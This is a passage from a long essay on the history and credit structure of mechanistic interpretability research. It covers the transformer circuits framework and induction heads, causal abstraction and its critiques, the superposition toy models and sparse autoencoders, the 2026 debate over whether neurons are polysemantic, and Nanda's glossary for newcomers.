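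1. When the model processed the first "urs", a head in the first layer attended to the token just before it and added to the stream at "urs" a record that this token was "D".
2. At the second "D", the induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "D". Its keys come from the stream, which now includes that record, so the first "urs" gets a high score.
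3. The head's OV part copies the token it attends to, which raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

At the second "urs", the same steps favor "ley". The head relies only on the repetition, not on stored information about the name. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a model a sequence of randomly chosen tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although ordinary statistics about which words follow which were useless for this sequence.

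This explanation is short because it splits the head in two. The QK part does the matching, the OV part does the copying, and the first-layer head affects only the keys. A picture of the attention weights alone would show the second "D" attending to "urs" but not why. It would also show a first-layer head that always attends one token back, which a reader could easily dismiss as trivial.

The paper also needed a correction because a bug in the team's software had distorted one diagram of how strongly the heads in the two layers connect. The corrected diagram still showed the link between induction heads and the previous-token head, but it showed more connections than the text had described. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The team put the old and new diagrams side by side on the paper's page.

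### Old mathematics put to a new use

Elhage and colleagues did not claim that most of their mathematics was new. They credited an earlier paper by Dong and colleagues with deriving the same sum over paths while studying a different question, and they assumed specialists already knew many of the other observations. They described their contribution as using this way of thinking to work out how models operate.

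By that description, the paper is distillation. It supports Olah and Carter's stronger claim better than Goh's momentum diagram did, because the restatement yielded a prediction about mistakes that anyone could look for in a model. But it does not show that the notation led to the discovery of induction heads. The team developed the framework over about a year of experiments and conversations, and say they cannot separate their individual contributions. Olah is credited with both the foundational ideas and the discovery, so the heads may have come before the description. In a February 2023 summary, Olah lists several groups that had reproduced the general results on induction heads, and one that had used a new method to describe them more rigorously.

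The paper's author contributions statement also gives formal credit for help with the writing, a kind of credit Distill's editors never received. It credits Nanda with "major pedagogical improvements to the draft", Nelson Elhage with editing for clarity, and several others with trying out explanations and reporting which ones worked.

The framework explains less about MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The team called this a major weakness of the paper. They expected their method to explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers.

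### Causal abstraction

Elhage and colleagues start from a network's equations and look for a readable form of them. Geiger and colleagues start from a simple algorithm that a researcher already has in mind and ask whether the network really works that way. They warn that without a precise test, an explanation can become a "just-so" story with no connection to what happens inside the network.

Causal abstraction represents both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule for computing its value from the other variables. The network is the low-level model, whose variables are its neurons, and the algorithm is the high-level model, with only a few variables.

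An alignment links a high-level causal model to a neural network by assigning each high-level variable its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. The alignment also includes a rule for translating each group's activations into a value of its variable.

An interchange intervention then tests the alignment. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, but replaces the activations in one group with those that a different input, called the source, produces. They make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. If the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

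In an invented example, a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The base input is (1, 2, 4), with a total of 7, and the source input is (5, 3, 6), with a total of 14. To replace S in the algorithm, we take 5 + 3 = 8 from the source and keep c = 4 from the base, so the algorithm predicts 12. The three networks below have two hidden units each, and all of them add perfectly.

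| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output after replacing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | a + b | c | unit 1 + unit 2 | 12 (unit 1) |
| Right-first | a | b + c | unit 1 + unit 2 | 11 (unit 1) or 10 (unit 2) |
| All-at-once | a + b + c | a + b − c | unit 1 | 14 (unit 1) or 7 (unit 2) |

The left-first network passes if S is aligned with unit 1. The right-first network fails under every translation rule, because its units don't determine S. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 3) both set its units to 1 and 6, but S is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second.

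A single test can succeed by luck, since replacing unit 1 of the right-first network gives the predicted answer if base and source have the same b. Geiger and colleagues therefore use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such tests in which network and algorithm give the same output. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the left-first network scores 100 percent and the right-first network, with S aligned to unit 1, scores 10 percent, even though both are equally accurate at addition.

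The all-at-once network needs another step because neither of its units holds a + b. Half the sum of the two units equals a + b, and half their difference equals c. A researcher can switch to these new coordinates, replace the half-sum with its value from the source, and switch back. That gives a half-sum of 8 and a half-difference of 4, so the units become 12 and 4, and the output is 12, as predicted. Researchers call such a change of coordinates an alignment map. Distributed alignment search uses training to find an alignment map, which is usually a rotation of the network's activations.

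The paper's main example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to work this way. With three shapes in four positions, there are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources when both intermediate results change. They provide code that confirms that the network matches the algorithm. When they instead trained a network on the task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm, but a learned rotation revealed the algorithm's steps.

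### Existing methods as special cases

The paper restates eleven methods as forms of causal abstraction. Eight fall into the groups below, and the other three are activation steering, causal tracing and differential binary masking.

| Method | What researchers do | Restated as |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replace an internal value with one from another run | An interchange intervention |
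| Path patching | Make the replacement along chosen routes only | Interchange interventions that build on one another |
| Causal mediation analysis | Measure how much of an input's effect passes through a component | A three-variable chain from input through component to output |
| Concept erasure, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing | Remove or scramble information and see what the model can still do | A three-variable model in which two causes share an effect |
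| Sparse autoencoders, distributed alignment search | Look for better units than single neurons | A change of coordinates |

Geiger and colleagues found that some researchers used "activation patching" only for interchange interventions, while others also used it for deleting a value or transforming it arbitrarily. They propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. Sparse autoencoders fit the causal abstraction framework less neatly because they reconstruct a model's activations only approximately, whereas a true change of coordinates loses no information.

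The common language also makes clear which methods examine a network's internals and which don't. LIME, a popular tool for explaining individual predictions, fits a simple model to a network's behavior near one input. In causal terms, this model has only two variables, the input and the output, so LIME would give the same explanation for all three adding networks above. LIME's creators counted it as an advantage that LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals. Geiger and colleagues reply that, for the same reason, it reveals nothing about what happens between input and output.

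### The objection to unrestricted alignment maps

Geiger and colleagues put no limit on the kind of alignment map. Many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information along directions in their activations. If it is true, rotations are sufficient. Geiger and colleagues worried that building the hypothesis into the theory might rule out real structure, and they wanted experiments to decide which units are useful.

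Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any alignment map, then under fairly mild conditions every network matches every algorithm for its task, so a perfect match would be uninformative.

The proof makes five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be finite or countably infinite, as the set of texts is. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart. For each possible output, every layer must have some setting of its activations that produces it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must already solve the task.

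Together these let the map act as a lookup table. Because each input produces different activations, the table can have an entry for every combination of base and source, and each entry can lead to activations that make the network output what the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the algorithm's computation. The left-first algorithm fails to fit the right-first adding network only because that network gives some different inputs the same activations. If the network had a third unit that stored b and had no effect on the output, units 1 and 3 would add up to a + b, and a suitable map would make the left-first algorithm fit perfectly, although the network would still add b and c first.

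Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be found in practice. They repeated the experiment on matching pairs, using small networks that took lists of numbers instead of shapes. With rotation-like maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, and this drop had seemed to show where the network keeps the intermediate results. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so that apparent finding disappeared. Even untrained networks with random weights reached more than 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy.

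Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, none of which could do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes a network that gets the answers right.

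In the matching-pairs experiment, one algorithm, which only copied the first item, scored about 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the information seemed to be present in the network.

### Which maps to allow

One reply is to keep the maps linear. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, and in the largest Pythia model the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model's ability did, as one would hope from a test of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues were drawn to the linear hypothesis for this reason but could not support their intuition with an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. There is also evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly.

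The all-at-once adding network shows that linear maps can still be misleading. It forms the total in a single step, and its output does not depend on unit 2. Yet with a plain rotation, an algorithm that first adds a and b gets a perfect score. The algorithm correctly predicts what happens when a researcher changes the half-sum, but it is a doubtful description of how the network reaches its answer without intervention.

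Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely new names, accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's real mechanism should still work on new names, whereas a lookup table would fail. But their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how much the test material differs from the training material, and there is no agreed rule for how different it should be. This reply fits Geiger and colleagues' view that experiments should decide, provided the experiments include such tests.

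Researchers can also report how complex a map needs to be. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, increasingly simple maps were enough for a perfect match. An earlier debate about probes suggests that reporting complexity will not settle the matter. A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, and a complex probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting information the network already represents. Researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but did not agree on one. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice of map must depend on the case, and that linear maps are reasonable where there is independent reason to expect linear features.

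The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises a separate objection to the definition of abstraction itself. It describes an algorithm that counts as a valid abstraction of a computation over one range of values but makes a wrong prediction over a larger range. A defender could answer that the algorithm and the computation are equivalent over the original range. The post argues in reply that interpretability aims to understand how a computation works, and that agreement on a limited set of inputs does not establish how it works. Here too, the obvious remedy is to test outside the original range.

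The unifying account still brought the benefit that Thurston expected from clear proofs. Sutter and colleagues took their central definitions from causal abstraction and the work that led to it, and they thank Atticus Geiger for feedback. Because so many methods now had a common statement, they could show in one theorem what goes wrong when the maps are unrestricted, instead of criticizing the methods one at a time.

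### The credit each work received

Geiger and colleagues submitted their paper in January 2023. According to the journal's record, they revised it in December 2024 and it was published in May 2025, 28 months after submission. The 64-page paper is peer-reviewed, a status Distill's founders had wanted for explanatory work.

Other researchers were using these ideas while the paper was still under review. In May 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) used causal abstraction to explain what mechanistic interpretability tries to do, and recommended it as a way to unify methods that intervene on a network. In October, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, presented the work as a unified framework for the field. The ideas were spreading without the journal's approval, though that approval may have helped the authors' careers.

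The Anthropic paper appeared on December 22, 2021, without journal review. Its authors thank several outside researchers for detailed comments, and readers later reported errors. A referee would probably not have caught the bug in the team's own software that caused the faulty diagram. The paper lacks a formal judgment from people with no stake in it, but this seems to have done little harm to its standing among other interpretability researchers. Geiger and colleagues cite it among the works that define mechanistic interpretability. It is harder to know whether a university department would value it as much, but most of its authors worked for an AI company and did not need a department's approval.

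How later papers use the two works is more informative than a citation count, which mixes papers that rely on a framework with papers that mention it in passing. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) cite the Anthropic paper alongside the original transformer paper to describe what a language model is. The two researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, are critical of much current interpretability research, but they use "residual stream" as an ordinary technical term without explaining its origin. The theorists of 2008 had predicted that successful conceptual work would come to seem obvious in this way.

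The vocabulary of causal abstraction has spread too, but it has more competition. Sutter and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy as their main measure, as do others who work on alignment maps. Ladner and Althoff are also concerned with whether an interpretation is faithful to the model, a concept that Geiger and colleagues set out to make precise. But they define it differently, as a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or similar stand-in can differ from the part of the model it replaces. Geiger and colleagues' definition is broad enough to allow many measures of faithfulness, so the two approaches need not conflict. This breadth also lets researchers keep using their own measures without learning the general theory.

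The difference probably has more to do with how much effort each work takes to use than with where it appeared. Anyone who studies transformers has to refer to the vectors that pass between layers, and can start using the term "residual stream" in a minute. Causal abstraction offers a standard of evidence, which takes much more work to apply. Its paper opens with a table of symbols and contains more than fifty numbered definitions, remarks and theorems. That precision made Sutter and colleagues' theorem possible, but it leaves readers with a lot of interpretive labor, which the short survey and the philosophical introduction partly reduced.

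Even the more accessible paper still needs explaining. In April 2026, more than four years after it appeared, a reader posted notes titled *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026). The reader explains the residual stream and the QK and OV circuits again, and calls the framework the foundation of everything that followed in mechanistic interpretability. That is too strong, since causal abstraction drew on older research on causality, but it shows how much credit a restatement of largely familiar mathematics can earn.

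## How one clear exposition spread the idea of superposition

Nine months after the transformer circuits framework, Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) took up an older conjecture that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. They showed this happening in networks small enough to draw on a page. Unlike the framework's equations for an attention head, which are true by algebra, superposition was a guess about what training produces. Much of the field planned its research around it, even though four years later nobody has settled whether it holds for large language models.

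### The toy model

Nobody knows in advance what features a real network represents, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. An input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the original:

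h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i in the compressed space, and Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The bias b adds a fixed number to each output, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error over all inputs, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance Iᵢ:

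loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − outputᵢ)²

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j measures how much the directions of features i and j overlap. If they overlap, an active feature j disturbs the output for feature i. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

In the basic experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

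A calculation with two features and one dimension shows what the network gains. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, give the features importance 1 and I (with I no larger than 1), and ignore the bias. With W = (1, 0), the network keeps the first feature and loses the second. The average cost is Ip/3, because a random number between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3. With W = (1, −1), the features point in opposite directions, and the output is correct unless both are active. In that case each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, which has a mean square of 1/6, so the average cost is (1 + I)p²/6. Storing both features is therefore cheaper when

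p < 2I/(1 + I)

By this comparison, two equally important features are worth storing together at any sparsity above zero. A feature one tenth as important as the other is worth storing only if it is active less than 18 percent of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found similarly sharp boundaries, which they compared to phase changes in physics.

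### Five features in two dimensions

The paper's best-known picture shows five features in a space with two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that when the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

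Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. The overlap between neighbors is cos 72° = 0.31, and between non-neighbors it is cos 144° = −0.81. The table shows the result when each active feature has the value 1 and the bias is −0.31.

| Active features | WᵀWx | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
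| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the bias cancels the positive interference. The bias also lowers feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can make up for this. With length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a feature with the value 1 comes out as exactly 1 and the others as 0, but a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as only 0.28. As a compromise, trained networks have a slight negative bias and adjusted lengths.

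When two neighboring features are active, the network happens to output both correctly. When features 1 and 3 are active, it loses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent from the input. When all five are active, their directions cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this input from one with no active features.

Sparsity makes these failures rare. If each of the five features is active 10 percent of the time, two or more are active together in 8 percent of inputs. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81 percent. The same problem limits larger networks. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as the square of the number of active features. With more powerful methods, it needs to grow only slightly faster than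 the number of active features, but a network layer is much simpler than those methods.

Elhage and colleagues found more structure than they had expected. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features tended to settle into shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. A feature in a pentagon gets two fifths of a dimension, and one in a tetrahedron gets three quarters. They thought this geometry might be too elegant to hold outside their toy model. They also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which showed that a network can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them.

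### From toy networks to language models

These experiments proved that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their case for superposition in language models was an inference. A language model seems to store information about a huge number of rare things, including people whose names make up far less than one in a million tokens. If it represents each of them as a direction, it probably has more directions than neurons, and many neurons will respond to several unrelated things. Researchers had already found many such polysemantic neurons. Some neurons in the toy networks also responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others, much like neurons in real language models, though the team called this resemblance only suggestive.

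Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "red" as (0.71, 0.71) and "blue" as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both colors, but the two directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by what neurons respond to. Elhage and colleagues also noted, in a late passage comparing their work with neuroscience, that every neuron can take part in representing every input even if the network has no more features than dimensions.

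The inference also assumes that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues considered this plausible, partly because researchers had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But they had no fully satisfying definition of a feature. They settled on a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

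### Earlier ideas and who received the credit

"Toy Models of Superposition" says that superposition "isn't a novel idea". The earliest version its authors knew of in artificial networks was work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings may be a sum of vectors for each meaning. Gabriel Goh, whose article on momentum appeared in Distill, extended this to other kinds of data. Researchers studying polysemantic neurons, including Olah, then arrived at a similar hypothesis.

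The mathematics is older still. Compressed sensing studies when a short list of measurements is enough to recover a much longer list that is mostly zeros. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, covers the harder case where nobody knows how the measurements combine the original numbers. Neuroscientists had long discussed distributed representations, in which many neurons together represent each thing. Elhage and colleagues compared their model with all three, and in an appendix they used a theorem from compressed sensing to bound how much a network like theirs could store. After publication they added further connections that readers had sent them, and said they did not understand that work well enough to review it.

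They therefore claimed to have contributed a demonstration of superposition and a theory of when it occurs, not the idea itself. Later writers have credited different people. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of an Anthropic paper from 2024, traces the modern idea to Arora and Goh. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the hypothesis as beginning as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and cites Olah's work from 2020. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long account of deep learning theory, credits Elhage and collaborators with developing the hypothesis and uses superposition to explain how polysemantic neurons arise. The theorists of 2008 had worried that a simple idea would lose credit once it seemed obvious, but here the people who made an older idea simple have received much of the credit for it.

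### Replications and sparse autoencoders

The paper was clear enough that researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and the safety organization Redwood Research reproduced many of its experiments from the description in an early draft, without using the team's code. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI called the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Anthropic published their comments below the paper, following the example of Distill's discussion articles.

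Some of the comments improved the theory. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features and one dimension, without the bias. He found an arrangement the team had missed, in which both features point in the same direction. It occurs when both are important and often active. In the calculation above with I = 1, giving both features a weight of 1/√2 produces a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss for opposite directions when p is above 4/7. Redwood found that the boundaries between arrangements look quite different with other activation functions than with the ReLU.

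Neel Nanda described a test of the assumption that features are directions. Other researchers had trained a language model on moves in the game Othello but failed to read the state of the board from it with a linear probe. Olah suggested that the model might use different features from the ones these researchers had tried to detect. Nanda then found that a linear probe works when trained to detect "my color" and "the opponent's color" instead of black and white. The assumption could easily have failed this test, although the result does not show that the directions overlap.

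Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that do not have it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. The second approach became the main research program. Its usual tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, followed this suggestion in preliminary work described below the paper. They created artificial data from known features and found that a sparse autoencoder recovered those features almost exactly. Their first results on a small language model, whose true features were unknown, were inconclusive.

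In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team wrote that the next major obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be engineering rather than science. The 2024 paper extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and credited the toy models with triggering the effort to apply dictionary learning. That is Anthropic's judgment of its own work, but *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* similarly credits the toy models paper with catalyzing research on sparse autoencoders. A reader who reviewed *Towards Monosemanticity* gave it much of the credit for the field's turn to the method, because it supplied rigorous early evidence. The toy models gave researchers a reason to try sparse autoencoders, and results on a real model seem to have persuaded many of them to continue.

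The idea also reached people outside the field. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it with a shape whose corners stand for concepts such as "dog", "heart" and "apple", and warns that activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". This is the error in the third row of the table above. The essay also says that the network in the 400-feature experiment had "only 30 neurons". Elhage and colleagues had called these hidden dimensions, because they reserved the word "neuron" for dimensions that an activation function makes special, a distinction that matters a great deal to the current dispute. By August 2026 the conjecture could serve as a premise for mathematics. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) starts from networks with many more features than neurons and concludes that the neurons must be polysemantic.

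### Problems with sparse autoencoders

Researchers criticized sparse autoencoders before they seriously questioned the superposition hypothesis behind them. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a language model's real activations at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao basically agreed. Nanda agreed too, but thought that it was difficult to convert the drop in performance into computing power and that nobody knew how to judge the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

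By 2025 Anthropic's team faced a further problem that followed from their superposition hypothesis. In the pentagon, neighboring features have an overlap of 0.31 even if they are unrelated, so a researcher who reads the connections between features from a model's weights will find many that are only side effects of limited space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this problem with another toy model in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and called it a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model in general, beyond its behavior on one example.

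Evaluation of sparse autoencoders has remained weak. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A sparse autoencoder can also score well while splitting one of the network's features into several. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even in a network without superposition, so finding them does not confirm superposition.

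Other researchers had meanwhile returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give about as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They used this to trace circuits of neurons without training a second network. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

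### The reassessment of late 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped introduce the superposition hypothesis, directly disputed it. Cammarata had given feedback on the toy models paper, and in 2019 had worked with Olah on the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In that circuit, from the image network InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

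Cammarata also retrained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run out of room, the smaller ones should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's messy neurons, but weaker evidence about language models, which must store far more rare facts.

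For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that roughly 90 percent of cases have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. An offshoot can look unrelated to someone who has not watched it develop. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the numbers as precise.

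The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues reports more exact measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some blocks of neurons, called experts. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the descriptions were enough to repair 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by switching a neuron off. The team accepts that some neurons really are polysemantic.

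In November, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap instead examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, even though a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the same name in both cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

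The practical results were more mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behavior.

Several researchers soon replied. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but regretted that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether it applies to those companies' unpublished architectures. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest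 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also found that the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's test rises from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent if it includes an always-active expert that Goodfire had left untouched.

These numbers weaken the claim that neurons give short explanations, since nobody can read 286,000 neurons for each token, but they do not show that any one neuron is hard to understand. inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of Cammarata's 90 percent estimate.

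Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggested that both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where it would cause too much interference. The relative sizes of the two support the claim about the residual stream. An MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the directions in which the neurons write must overlap. If most neurons have separate jobs, as Cammarata argues, then the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition as Elhage and colleagues defined it. Showing that neurons have separate jobs would therefore refute the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but not the more general superposition hypothesis.

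Other evidence challenges the assumption that features are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should only have strengthened that concept. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may not resemble anything the model uses on its own, but they show that adding directions can have effects that the toy model does not predict.

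### Whether clarity delayed the doubts

The clear exposition sped up the testing of the toy model. Outsiders reproduced its main results before the paper was published, and they soon corrected parts of the theory and tried its proposed remedy. A vague statement of the same conjecture would have given them much less to test.

Researchers took longer to test the claim about real networks. The InceptionV1 circuit had been public since 2020, and anyone could have looked for a second example or checked whether later neurons used the first. Cammarata, who knew the evidence as well as anyone, had also believed the standard account. Such checks probably seemed unnecessary because a simple mechanism had been shown to work in small networks, especially once the search for features had become its own research program.

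But researchers also had independent reasons to give up on neurons. When a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14 points. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now blames the tools of the time, and the recent studies of language models depended on AI agents that did not exist then. So part of the delay would have happened no matter how the hypothesis was explained. The retraining of InceptionV1 relied mainly on ordinary improvements to image networks, so that test is more likely to have come late because few people saw a need for it.

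The way "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) was written may have contributed too. It states doubts about real networks near the beginning, but leaves the warning that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition to the discussion of neuroscience near the end. The part that popular accounts repeated, the pentagon, is in the opening pages.

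## Guides for newcomers and the history they taught

In 2022 Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transformer circuits framework, published a long reference work for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. In the entry that defines polysemantic neurons, where a beginner would see it, he warns that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. "Toy Models of Superposition" includes the same warning, but late in the paper.

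Nanda also divided superposition into two kinds, which he named bottleneck and neuron superposition. Bottleneck superposition occurs when a model only stores features in a narrow space, such as the residual stream. Neuron superposition occurs when neurons compute with more features than there are neurons. He found the first kind unsurprising, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has to fit into a stream of 768 dimensions, and suspected that the second would be harder for a model to manage. Linsefors made much the same distinction in the dispute of 2026. Nanda sharpened the idea while explaining it, which is a small example of what Olah and Carter had in mind.

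Guides like this one are closer to pure distillation than most of what Distill or Anthropic published on interpretability, because they mainly explain results already reported in other papers. Their intended readers were newcomers, who could also learn the field's history from them, including who had invented what.

### Nanda's glossary and reading lists

Nanda wrote the glossary to "resolve some research debt". He thought the field's papers were mostly well written, but their jargon was spread across many of them and they weren't designed to introduce the whole subject. Readers can look up a term when they meet it in a paper, or read the glossary from the top for an overview of the field. The entries cover features, circuits, linear algebra, training, transformers, techniques, software and open models. Nanda tries to explain why each idea matters and where it misleads people, and he admits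 when an idea is vague. He calls a feature "a fuzzy and non-rigorous idea" and explains it with examples such as "this text is a Bible verse". Several of the technique entries link to working code in TransformerLens, his library for loading open language models and changing their activations.

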